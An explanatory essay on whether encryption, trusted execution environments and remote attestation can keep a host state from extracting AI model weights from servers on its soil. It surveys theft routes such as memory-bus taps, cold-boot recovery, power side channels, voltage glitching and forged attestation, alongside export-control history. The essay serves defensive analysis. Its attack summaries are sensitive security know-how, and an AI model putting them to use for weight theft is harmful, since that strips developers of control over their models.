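# Whether cryptography can protect AI model weights from a state that physically holds the servers

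## What happens to weights inside a server, and what a host state can do there

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and they are the product of the computing power, data and research that its developer put into it. When a developer serves its model from a data center in another country, that country's government, the host state, can enter the building, seize the machines that hold the weights and take them apart. An old maxim of computer security holds that whoever has a machine eventually gets what is in it. There are several claims to the contrary: that some processors can shield data from their own operator, that keys can stay in the developer's country, that computers can work on encrypted data without decrypting it, and that a casing can erase its contents when someone opens it. The question is whether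 any of these methods, alone or together, can keep the weights from a host state that physically holds the servers.

### Why one copy is enough

Training is the expensive part of making a model. The American research organization RAND (2024), in its report on securing model weights, estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI arithmetic). A thief with a copy of the weights skips the training and, by RAND's account, needs only two more things. The first is enough computing power to run the model, which is a tiny fraction of what training requires, and which a state with a campus full of GPUs on its soil already has. The second is the architecture, the plan of layers into which the weights fit. Developers find the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it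 is small enough for an engineer to memorize. A thief may also be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

The loss is also permanent. A developer can't revoke a copy of the weights on someone else's machines the way it can replace a stolen password or cut off an abusive customer. Whoever holds the copy can run the model without monitoring and retrain it to remove the developer's restrictions. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

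### From the disk to the GPU

Encryption turns data into a string of bytes that looks random to anyone without the key, which is a short secret number. With a 256-bit key and a sound modern cipher, an attacker would have to guess among about 10^77 candidates, too many for any computer to try. The developer can therefore guard a 32-byte key instead of every copy of a huge file.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology it is named after, distinguishes three states of data in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Data is at rest on a disk, in transit on a network, and in use while a processor works on it. Engineers have long known how to encrypt data in the first two states. Encrypting data in use is harder, as the path of the weights through a server shows.

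The developer encrypts the weights at home and sends the encrypted file to storage in the foreign building. When a server starts up, it fetches this file over the building's network. In the reference design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, a separate key server sends the decryption key only after the machine has proved what it is and what software it runs. Then either the GPU receives the encrypted file and decrypts it internally, or the main processor (the CPU) decrypts it in a protected area and re-encrypts it for the GPU to decrypt. In both cases, the unencrypted weights end up in the GPU's own memory.

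They have to be plain because of how the arithmetic works. Each layer of the model multiplies incoming numbers by weights and adds up the products:

y_i = Σ_j w_ij · x_j

Suppose a model has to multiply a weight of 0.5 by 4, which gives 2. If an ordinary cipher has encrypted the 0.5 as the byte 183, the multiplication gives 732 instead. No key can turn 732 back into 2, because a good cipher by design destroys every arithmetic relation between the encrypted value and the original. Fully homomorphic encryption preserves such relations, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature in 2025 for AI at the scale and speed that users expect.

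NVIDIA's guide *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a "critical exposure window" that opens when software decrypts a model for processing. For a model that answers users all day, that window lasts as long as the service runs, because the weights stay decrypted in GPU memory between questions.

Encryption in use is the general name for attempts to cover this gap, and most of them rest on three pieces of hardware machinery.

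A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields running code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the administrator. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from reading the data inside it or changing the data or code. It counts anyone with physical access to the hardware as an outsider.

A hardware root of trust is a secret key and a piece of fixed code that the manufacturer builds into a chip. The chip's other security claims all derive from this root, but nothing deeper verifies the root itself. The *roots of trust* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted".

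Remote attestation is a signed report that lets a distant party check what a chip is and what software it runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes protecting AI models among the uses of attestation. In that use, a manufacturer hands over the model, or the key to it, only after the device passes the check, and the possible attackers include the customer who owns the device.

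Handing over the key on those terms is key release, and running workloads inside TEEs, on CPUs or on GPUs, is confidential computing.

### An illustrative rack

The calculations from here on use a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (roughly the same as weights). At one byte each, they take up 10^12 bytes, or 1 TB. The developer runs the model on a single rack of 72 GPUs in a campus abroad.

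A model and rack like those in the example already exist. The open model Kimi-K2-Instruct has a trillion parameters and ships with 8-bit weights, according to its deployment guide, vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct*. NVIDIA sells the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs, each GPU with 288 GB of memory. If the operator spreads the weights evenly across the rack, each GPU holds about 14 GB of them, or 5% of its memory. The rest is free for users' conversations or further copies of the model.

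Each GPU holds a slice of the model that does not run by itself, so a state that attacks GPUs one at a time has to succeed 72 times to get the whole model. That number depends on how the operator deploys the model. The vLLM guide gives 16 GPUs as the smallest deployment for Kimi-K2 at 8 bits, so a thief would need to read only 16 chips if the operator packed the model that tightly. The operator can also store the weights in less than one byte each. The title of a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*, gives 591 GB for a trillion-parameter model in a format of roughly four bits per weight.

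The 32-byte key matters more than the split into 72 slices, because a state that obtains the key can decrypt the stored file and get every slice at once. The first thing to establish about an attack on this rack is therefore whether it yields the key or only pieces of the weights.

The size of frontier models does very little to protect them from a state that holds the servers. A terabyte crosses a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 80 seconds and fits on a pocket-sized drive. RAND counts size as a help to defenders because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block, which is true when a hacker has to move the file out through a monitored network.

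### Ten routes to the weights

The host state has ten routes to the weights, ordered roughly from the outside of the machine to the inside. The last three do not fit this order.

1. Take disks or switched-off servers.
2. Read the traffic between machines inside the building.
3. Control the host software, meaning the operating system and the layers beneath it.
4. Read the memory buses, the wiring between a processor and its memory.
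5. Forge attestation with a key extracted from a genuine chip.
6. Open the chip and read or change signals on the silicon.
7. Measure the machine's power use and emissions.
8. Compel or recruit the people who hold keys or sign firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip).
9. Learn from the model's outputs.
10. Switch off, seize or destroy the machines.

On routes 1 and 2 the state mostly collects encrypted data. It can still store this data and wait for a leaked key or a broken cipher, a risk that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as "harvest now, decrypt later". Route 2 also includes a less obvious target, the fast links inside the rack over which the 72 GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the security of such links. NVIDIA's later Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the links between GPUs as well as every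 bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The technology site VentureBeat called it the first rack to extend confidential computing that far.

Designers made TEEs to defend against route 3. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read every program's memory, and a TEE removes that ability. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) stress in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that these designs address software attackers, and that the TEEs now dominant in servers gave up some resistance to physical attack for speed. That tradeoff is a drawback for a developer whose adversary physically holds the servers.

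Physical possession starts to matter with routes 4 and 6. On route 4, an attacker might insert a memory-bus interposer, a device between the processor and memory that records or alters the data passing through it. He might also chill the memory modules and remove them before their contents fade. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects TEEs to protect against bus monitoring and cold extraction, though it says the extent of protection varies by chip. It treats route 6, the invasive attack, as out of scope. On that route, an attacker scrapes a chip down layer by layer or probes it with an electron microscope.

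Route 5 targets the key, so the split across 72 GPUs doesn't prevent it. A state with the signing key from one genuine chip can sign a report describing a protected environment and send it from an unprotected machine. If the developer's key server accepts the report, it sends the state the key to the weights.

The Consortium's document gives a worked example of route 7. Many signature schemes rely on multiplying a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number n. A simple program goes through n bit by bit, performing a doubling for each 0 and a doubling followed by an addition for each 1. If the two operations draw different amounts of power, someone with a meter on the supply line can read n from the power trace without touching the protected memory. A dummy addition after each 0 fixes this toy case, but real leaks are harder both to exploit and to fix. Numbers like n serve as signing keys,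 so success on route 7 can open route 5.

The people on route 8 may never come near the rack. They include staff who can edit the key server's rules and whoever loads secret keys into chips at the factory. They also include the cloud provider that runs the building, if the developer rents its key server from that provider too. The Consortium again declares attacks during the factory key-loading stage out of scope.

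Routes 9 and 10 have little to do with confidential computing. The model's answers leave the machine by design, and the host can buy access like any other customer. Switching off the rack doesn't give the state the weights, but it does give it leverage over the developer and everyone who depends on the service. The Consortium says that current TEEs do not address attacks on availability.

The aim stated in the Consortium's document also bears on all ten. It is to make an attack by the machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", though the document concedes that nation states may weigh such considerations differently. The industry thus measures success against the attacker's budget, and in this case the attacker can draw on state funds.

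### Covert and open hosts

How far a state can go along these routes depends on whether it minds being found out.

A host state working covertly has to keep the developer from noticing. If it emptied the rack for a month or let dozens of GPUs fail in the same week, the developer would see the gaps in its logs and might stop sending keys. The state will therefore prefer hidden taps, control of the software, an insider, and perhaps a few machines diverted on the way to repair. As long as the developer notices nothing, it keeps releasing keys to machines that the state is working on, and each new model it ships to the campus comes within the state's reach.

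A host state that acts openly can seize every machine with soldiers or a court order and study them in a laboratory for years. But from the first day, the developer stops releasing keys and sends no more models. If the machines lose power during the seizure, the unencrypted weights in their memory disappear, and the state is left with encrypted disks and whatever secrets survive inside the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine has to load weights. This also helps against an open seizure, because the state then finds no running key server to trick into releasing keys.

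These are the two ends of a range. A state could secretly tap the rack for a year, then seize it once the taps stop being useful. A defense that assumes only one kind of host would not account for a state that does both.

Each route falls into one of three classes. A route is closable in principle if a known design leaves the state with only scrambled data, so that the remaining work is to build the design without mistakes. It is closable with major drawbacks if the developer can block it, but the added expense, lost speed or inconvenience might defeat the purpose of hosting abroad. It cannot be closed if nothing the developer does to the hardware or the ciphers affects it, as when the host cuts the power.

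## The view that physical possession defeats every protection

The best-known wording of the maxim comes from *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, a list that Microsoft's security response team published in 2000. According to its third rule, once a "bad guy" has unrestricted physical access to your computer, "it's not your computer anymore". Culp's *10 Immutable Laws of Security Administration* (2000), a companion list for administrators, followed shortly afterward.

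The team's examples are modest. An intruder could smash the machine with a sledgehammer, hold it for ransom, read its hard drive on another computer, or swap the keyboard for one with a hidden radio transmitter. Encryption protects the data on a stolen drive, and the transmitter wouldn't capture model weights because they aren't typed. The rule alone therefore doesn't prove much about a modern server.

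Anderson and Kuhn (1996) made a better case for the maxim four years earlier in *Tamper Resistance*, which studied smartcards and other chips that have to keep secrets from the people who carry them. They used IBM's ranking of attackers, which puts clever outsiders at the bottom, knowledgeable insiders in the middle, and funded organizations at the top. A funded organization can assemble teams of specialists and buy the best tools, as a host state can. A senior official at a government agency read a draft of the paper and told them that nobody can keep a chip's contents from such an opponent and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". Anderson and Kuhn name neither the official nor the agency, so the attacks they describe are better evidence than the remark.

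### The argument in steps

The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To use a secret, a machine must at some point hold it in readable form.
2. Whoever holds the machine has time, laboratories and further copies of it to practice on.
3. Every physical barrier costs a finite amount to defeat.
4. Therefore a rich enough holder gets the secret.

The premise that the weights are present in readable form is true of the example rack of 72 GPUs, where they stay decrypted in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. It would be false of a machine that computed on encrypted weights.

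The holder may not need to find the secret, because he can sometimes make the machine use it for him. Kuhn did this to the Dallas DS5002FP, a chip used in payment terminals and pay-television equipment. A European signals agency had called the chip's family the most secure processors on general sale. The chip kept its key inside and encrypted everything it stored in external memory, much as many TEEs now do.

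Without learning the key, Kuhn fed the chip guesses in place of the encrypted instructions it expected from memory and watched how it reacted. He was looking for an instruction that sends a byte out of the chip. This instruction consists of two fixed bytes followed by the byte to send. The two fixed bytes have 2^16 = 65,536 possible encrypted values, and at over 300 tries per second he could try them all in under four minutes. With the right pair, the output depended on the third byte. He then tried all 256 values of that byte, which gave him a complete decryption table for one memory address. Later addresses typically took fewer than 2,500 tries each. With enough tables, he could write a short encrypted program that made the chip send out its entire memory.

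Apart from an ordinary PC, the equipment cost about $300, and the attack took less than three months to develop in a student laboratory. This search relied on the chip encrypting data one byte at a time. Modern ciphers encrypt blocks of 16 bytes, for which the same search could take 2^128 tries. But a TEE, like this chip, can still decrypt data for an attacker even if its key never leaks.

A state can buy GPUs of the same model to practice on and ruin as many as it likes. Anderson and Kuhn report that researchers in Cambridge reverse-engineered Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and that such a job usually uses up about six chips.

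Physical possession doesn't guarantee a state enough time to extract the weights. A host that acts covertly can't work freely, and one that acts openly may lose the weights in memory during the seizure. The premise that the state has time is strongest when it seizes the building and keeps the rack powered, because it then has readable weights in the machines and no reason to hide. The remaining obstacles are the shielding inside the chips and whatever the developer has programmed the software to do when it loses contact.

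Extra copies of the model also make a defense that relies on the attacker's mistakes much weaker. Suppose an attack on a running GPU extracts its slice of the weights nine times out of ten and wipes the slice otherwise. On a single rack, the chance of getting all 72 slices is 0.9^72, or about 1 in 2,000. If three racks on the campus run the same model with the same split, the state loses a slice for good only if it fails on all three copies, which happens 1 time in 1,000. Its chance of getting the whole model is then 0.999^72, or about 93%.

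Anderson and Kuhn report in their paper that they exposed a working smartcard processor with $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy. A much more expensive tool, the focused ion beam workstation, can cut and redraw the wiring on a chip. It cost several million dollars in 1996, but pay-television pirates rented time on one. Costs of this size wouldn't stop a state with a large AI campus. The campus under development in Abu Dhabi is expected to cost over $30 billion, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*.

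Still, a finite cost of attack doesn't by itself show that possession defeats every protection. The holder must also be able to afford the attack and complete it while the weights are still worth having. A state may not be able to buy a technique that no one has invented yet, and it can't recover a secret that a failed attempt has destroyed. The argument does establish that defeating physical protection has a finite cost. Whether any real barrier raises that cost beyond a state's means is an empirical question.

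### Where the argument stops

The argument only covers secrets that are present in readable form. If a state seizes disks with the encrypted weights, and the key has never been in the country, better equipment for examining the disks won't help, because they contain nothing from which to recover the key. Guessing the key is infeasible, so the state has to get it from somewhere else.

Microsoft's list allows for this exception. According to its seventh law, anyone determined enough can find a key stored on the computer, however well hidden, because the software has to be able to find it too. The team advised storing keys offline, which in 2000 meant exporting them to a floppy disk. Together, the two laws support the narrower maxim that whoever has a machine eventually gets whatever the machine itself can read.

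Under the narrower version, a developer can lose a rack that has never received the key, or the storage servers that feed it, without exposing the weights. In principle, then, encryption can protect the weights against theft of disks and switched-off servers. It can also, in principle, protect them against tapping of the traffic between machines, provided that the developer encrypts all of it, including traffic on the fast links inside the rack. The maxim does apply to a rack that is serving users.

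Encryption cannot stop a state from destroying the servers it holds or demanding a ransom for them. If "not your computer" means the developer can no longer count on the machine to run, then the law holds without exception.

### What happened to earlier secrets

In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman and colleagues showed that ordinary computer memory fades over seconds or minutes after losing power, so weights held there do not vanish at once. When they cooled the chips to about −50 °C with an upturned can of compressed air, fewer than 1% of the bits had decayed after ten minutes. An attacker could restart the computer with a small program, or move the memory modules to another machine, and search the contents for encryption keys. The researchers defeated several popular disk-encryption products this way, including Microsoft's BitLocker. Anderson and Kuhn had described a similar effect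 in 1996 for a different type of memory, which could hold its contents for minutes or hours under liquid nitrogen.

The decay of a few bits does little to protect a key. If 1% of bits decay, a 256-bit key has on average between two and three wrong bits. About nine billion keys differ from the recovered one in at most five bits, and a computer can try them all in minutes. Halderman and colleagues used faster methods that exploit the extra values a cipher computes from its key and keeps in memory.

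The attack only partly applies to AI servers. GPU memory sits in the same package as the processor, so nobody can unplug it and carry it off. Many servers have removable CPU memory modules, but many TEEs encrypt what they write there. Even so, a developer who plans to cut the power in an emergency should not count on the secrets disappearing at that instant.

Pay television is closer to the developer's situation, because a broadcaster has to put its secrets in the homes of people with a motive to extract them. Some early subscriber cards came with every channel enabled, and the broadcaster sent a signal to switch off the channels a customer hadn't paid for. Subscribers covered one of the card's electrical contacts with tape, which kept the signal from changing the card's memory and let them cancel their subscriptions and go on watching. After later cards removed that weakness, pirates used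 ion beams to attack them.

But a broadcaster whose card has been broken can issue a new one. Anderson and Kuhn similarly advised engineers to design systems so that an attacker who penetrates a moderate number of devices doesn't cause a disaster. A developer can do this for keys by giving every machine its own, but not for weights, because every copy of a model contains the same ones and the developer can't recall them. Pay television's history of tolerable losses therefore isn't reassuring here.

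Games consoles provide the best evidence against this view. The attacker owns the console, keeps it at home for as long as he likes, and can buy more. Microsoft released the first Xbox in 2001, and within months Andrew Huang, a student at MIT, had read a secret key off the wiring between two of its chips. For the Xbox One of 2013, Microsoft's engineers treated the owner as the attacker and trusted nothing outside the main chip. No one publicly broke the console's lowest layer of security for more than twelve years.

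That record ended in March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack that broke the original 2013 model. He used precisely timed dips in the supply voltage to make the processor skip protections in its startup code. Microsoft can't patch that code on consoles already sold, because it is part of the silicon. Anderson and Kuhn had described the same family of attacks thirty years earlier. A brief change in voltage disrupts some transistors but not others, which makes the processor execute a wrong instruction. The attacker varies the timing until that instruction is useful.

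Both sides can cite the Xbox One. The maxim includes the word "eventually", and the console was eventually broken, but twelve years of protection would satisfy most developers of a model they expect to replace much sooner. However, the attackers were mostly hobbyists, and their motive was weaker than usual because Microsoft let owners run their own programs in an official developer mode. A state with a chip laboratory might have needed far less time, and it wouldn't have made its success public. The Xbox One is therefore good evidence that careful design can hold off amateurs with unlimited physical access, but weak evidence about states.

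### Keeping the weights at home

If physical possession defeats every protection, the developer should choose who holds the servers. The strict policy is to run the most valuable models only at home and send older or smaller ones abroad. A looser policy allows the weights to go abroad, but only to sites with the developer's own walls and guards.

Microsoft faced this choice in 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company backed by the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and its president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board. In a Reuters interview that May, Smith said a second phase of the deal could involve exporting model weights. *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, the version of the interview carried by Free Malaysia Today, reported that no one could yet encrypt weights in use and that Smith thought the promising technical approaches were at least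 a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center for AI chips and weights, with restricted access.

His estimate of the timing was reasonable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published their design for confidential inference in 2025, and racks with encrypted internal links followed in 2026. But the inner vault keeps out G42's employees, visitors and burglars, not a government that can order all the doors opened.

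The contract had a similar limit. Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42, enforce them through arbitration in London, and seize G42's assets in many countries. These remedies give a company a strong reason to comply, but they bind the state behind it much less, and no arbitrator can get back a copy of the weights. At the time, each company gave security assurances to its own government, but the United States and the UAE had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology.

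Researchers in Washington gave broader reasons for keeping model weights in the United States. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer, for *Why AI companies are eyeing the Middle East*, that he expected weights to be "significantly harder" to secure adequately if developers build abroad. Konstantin Pilz, who studies semiconductors, said one reason is that American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft in other countries. Both worried more about adversaries such as China than about the host country. Their argument still supports the policy, because building abroad gives the host ways to steal the weights in addition to those available to other thieves.

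The policy's main drawback is that it limits the electricity available to developers. Transformer cited a forecast that AI data centers worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while American generating capacity was likely to grow by only 30. Gulf states can build power plants quickly and have money to invest. A developer that keeps its best model at home may therefore have to ration access to it. In the terms used for the ten routes, the policy is "closable with major drawbacks" because it shuts out the host state but gives up the capacity that made hosting abroad attractive.

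### What American export rules require

The US government briefly seemed likely to settle part of this question by regulation. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a new control on model weights as well as controls on chips. The weight control applied to closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, if they were trained with 10^26 or more operations. A summary on the legal site JD Supra described it as a worldwide license requirement. The law firm King & Spalding explained that it also covered some weights produced outside the United States, if the chips were made with American technology or equipment.

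Under a large exception to the requirement, companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights without a license to anywhere but arms-embargoed countries. But the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that the bureau would allow storage of the most advanced American weights abroad only under "stringent security conditions". The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, which is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one he can download.

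Those conditions never took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The weights control remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

Meanwhile, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, moved the UAE into a group with close American allies. It lets approved buyers in the UAE import advanced AI chips without a license. These buyers include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, among them Microsoft and OpenAI. G42 and Core42 have until April 6, 2027, to become American companies or apply to the bureau to stay on the list, a period that Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The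 UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) gives as 270 days.

The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. June Park, a political economist, told the business newsletter EnterpriseAM that it might mean moving headquarters, accepting an American parent company, or changing the shareholders. Any of these would give American courts and regulators more power over the firm that operates the racks, but the racks would stay in the UAE, whose police and army could enter the building as easily after April 2027 as before.

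The list of approved buyers also covers the UAE's own government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces. This matters more to the possession argument than G42's status, because a host state needs GPUs both to practice opening them and to run a stolen model. The July rule lets the UAE buy them openly. There is no sign that it intends either use, but a defense here cannot assume that the host will struggle to obtain the hardware.

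*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the bureau's rules again, taking effect that November 19. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau notes "has never been enforced". It also now requires a license for chips going to any data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or arms-embargoed countries, or whose parent company is based there. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, with an exclusion for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The UAE keeps its exception for approved buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

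The classification for model weights and the special authorization for data centers both ended with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and its summary lists no new requirement for weights in their place. The explanatory text of the July rule contains no condition on weights either. These measures govern who may buy the chips or rent them over a network. They leave developers to decide which weights to put on chips abroad and how to guard them.

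Individual licenses or the US–UAE technology agreement of May 2025 could still contain unpublished terms about weights. The National reported that the UAE was among nine American partners that pledged in November 2026 to safeguard sensitive AI technology, though such a pledge gives limited protection if the UAE itself tries to take the weights. If G42 and Core42 have to apply for renewed approval, the bureau will judge them case by case on national security grounds and could ask for storage conditions. Donald Trump also threatened that November to tax American companies that build data centers overseas. If he carries out the threat, it could keep more weights in the United States than any of these rules.

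### Guards on foreign soil

A developer that does go abroad can post its own guards around the racks or ask its government to send soldiers, but either can stay only as long as the host state allows. Private guards work under local law, and the host can quickly withdraw their permits. Soldiers need an agreement between governments, which the host can also end.

The United States faced this problem with nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, when it kept about 7,000 of them in countries from Turkey to Germany. As Anderson and Kuhn recount, officials worried that an ally might seize the weapons in a time of tension, because the American forces on the spot had only token custody. President Kennedy ordered the military to bring the weapons under positive control or remove them. Engineers fitted the weapons with locks that open only with a code held elsewhere, and later added mechanisms that wreck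 a stolen weapon. They assumed that a renegade government would sacrifice several bombs to get one that worked.

Anderson and Kuhn describe nuclear weapons as protected by armed forces and surprise inspections as well as technical measures, a combination that they say had so far prevented theft. They put the expense and inconvenience orders of magnitude above what even a major bank would tolerate. Weights are harder to guard than warheads in one respect, because a thief can copy them without removing anything.

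Diplomatic status offers a legal version of the same protection. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a data center in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval. No Gulf state has such an arrangement yet. Jesse Marks, who runs a research consultancy, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" for a country to host sensitive work that it can't see. The protection also depends on Luxembourg valuing its relations with Estonia more than the contents of the servers, not on a physical barrier. A host state might not have the same priorities if the servers held a frontier model.

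Guards do make covert work much harder. The host would struggle to fit hidden taps to a rack while someone who reports to the developer is watching, and expelling the guards would reveal its intent. If the guards can keep intruders out for a few minutes, they can also cut power to the racks, so the data in memory starts to fade before anyone reaches it.

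## The view that attested hardware shuts out the building's owner

Companies that sell confidential computing agree that a developer can't rely on whoever controls the building, but they argue that it doesn't have to. If the processor prevents the server's own administrators from accessing the weights, it matters much less who employs those administrators or can give them orders. According to NVIDIA's guide, the technology "minimizes who must be trusted".

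### Who the developer still has to trust

A host state can get the weights from an ordinary server just by ordering one administrator to copy them from memory and keep quiet about it, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers proprietary models on customers' own servers, divides roles in a new way. The platform operator runs the machines, firmware, network and storage. The developer relies on the operator to keep the service available, but never gives it the unencrypted weights or their key, or lets it see the decrypted memory. The developer writes the rules for releasing the key, a key-release authority applies them, and a software supplier provides the tools that collect and check the attestation evidence.

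The developer therefore has to trust the chip makers, along with a few software and key-management firms, instead of the people who run the building. For a developer worried about a host state, this looks like a good trade. The operator's staff live under the host's laws, and the state can secretly pressure any of them. There are few chip makers, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies beyond the reach of a Gulf state's police. A deliberate weakness in their chips would also endanger all their other customers. The developer can also check signed evidence before it sends the key, instead of relying on the operator's promises.

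Supporters can also answer the possession argument by accepting that whoever has a machine eventually gets whatever it can read, but replying that the weights can be read only inside a few chips. The state may hold the building, the racks and the circuit boards, but it would find only encrypted data outside those chips.

### From the factory to the key

The protocol behind this claim uses two standard tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. The holder of a private key uses it to make digital signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key.

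Attestation starts at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and certifies the matching public key. This stops the host from passing off a software imitation as a real processor, because the imitation would have no certified key. The developer has to trust that nobody at the factory kept a copy of the private key.

When the server starts, it performs a measured boot. A fixed piece of code in the chip hashes the first layer of software before running it. That layer hashes the next one, and so on up to the program that runs the model. The chip combines the results in a register that software can add to but can't overwrite:

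r_new = H(r_old, H(next layer))

Suppose the host modifies the operating system to copy the weights to a disk. The modified system has a different hash, and the register already contains that hash when the modified code starts running, so the code can't hide its own presence. The developer still has to trust the fixed code that takes the first measurement. A hash also only identifies a program, so an approved program with an undiscovered bug passes the check.

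The developer's key server then sends the machine a random number it has never used before. The chip puts this number and the measurements into a report and signs it. Without the random number, the host could save a good report, replace the software, and then send the old report to the key server.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel's server processors produce such a report. The processor computes a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that requires a secret key. The code covers the measurements of the protected software and of Intel's management module, plus any data that the protected software adds. A separate Intel program, which also runs in a TEE, checks the authentication code because the host's untrusted software delivers the report. The program then converts the report into a signed "quote" that outsiders can verify. The developer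 trusts the chip and Intel's program to keep their keys secret.

The key server has no prior record of this chip, so it checks a chain of certificates. The manufacturer's root key signs an intermediate key's certificate, and the intermediate key signs the chip's certificate. The key server needs only the root's public key in advance. The chain stops a state from passing off an otherwise valid report signed with keys it generated itself. It also makes the developer dependent on whoever controls the manufacturer's signing keys.

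Developers may delegate part of this check. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a workflow in which the key server forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which can pass it on to online services run by NVIDIA or Intel. If the evidence is good, the machine receives a token and exchanges it for the key. A developer that uses a chip maker's service trusts that company both to build the chip and to judge the evidence.

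A valid signature shows only that a genuine chip produced the report, and that chip might be running the state's own software. The key server therefore compares the measurements with those of builds the developer has approved, and withholds the key from all others. It should also refuse approved software running in debug mode, which would let the host inspect it as it runs.

This step is only as secure as the approved software. The software can't safely contain secrets, because the host can read and reverse-engineer the file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that works for many models and whose source code all parties can audit. Ideally, each party can compile the source and get an identical file, so that nobody can add a function unnoticed.

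They also warn of an attack called "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Suppose the developer finds a hole in version 1 of its loader and releases version 2, but leaves version 1 on the approved list. The host can start version 1, obtain a genuine report and the key, and then exploit the hole, even though the hardware works as designed.

The protected software creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public half in the attestation report, so the chip's signature covers it. The key server releases the weights' key by encrypting it with this public half. The host carries the reply but can't open it, because the private half never leaves the TEE. This also stops the host from presenting a report from an honest machine and collecting the key on another. The developer still has to trust everyone who can change the key server's rules.

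### Inside the two chips

The key usually goes to a protected virtual machine on the CPU. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that no software can read, which shuts out the host's operating system and administrators.

By default, the virtual machine does not trust the GPU. Before sending it any weights, the virtual machine requests a separate signed report that covers the GPU's firmware and shows whether its confidential mode is on. The CPU and GPU then agree on a session key and encrypt everything that passes between them, so a tap on the connection yields nothing readable. In confidential mode, the GPU also disables debugging tools and performance counters that could reveal what it is processing. In the example rack, the developer has to check 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs this way, for a total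 of 108 chips.

A GPU without a confidential mode can still sit behind a protected CPU, but the weights then cross the connection between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach "is not airtight".

The developer has to trust the isolation circuits in both the CPU and the GPU, which often come from different makers. When the weights pass through the CPU decrypted, a failure in either chip is enough to expose them. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's other arrangement, only the GPU decrypts the weights, so a CPU failure would not expose them, though a GPU failure still would.

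### What the protection costs in speed

The GPU does its arithmetic on decrypted numbers, so the arithmetic need not slow down. The slowdown occurs mainly when data moves between chips.

In the example rack, each GPU receives its 14 GB slice of the weights once, at startup. If encryption limited the transfer to 5 GB per second, loading would take about three seconds. After that, the CPU mostly sends users' text to the GPUs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) is about 4 KB at four bytes per token, which is trivial to encrypt.

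The traffic between GPUs is much heavier. A model with 60 layers that passes 7,000 two-byte numbers from each layer to the next produces 60 × 7,000 × 2 = 840,000 bytes of intermediate results per token. At 10,000 tokens per second, that is 8.4 GB per second, even if each result crosses a link only once. A large model therefore needs encryption circuits built into the links, such as those NVIDIA announced for the Vera Rubin NVL72.

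Chantasantitam and colleagues measured a related overhead on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Their system adds hashes of models, datasets and results to the attestation, so that a regulator or customer can check claims about how a developer trained or ran a model. This added less than 11% to the time of common operations. The figure excludes the overhead of confidential computing itself, so it doesn't measure how much serving capacity the basic protection uses.

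### Closed models on customers' premises

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design is a set of engineering principles and does not describe a service that Anthropic runs in other people's buildings. Google has gone further in practice.

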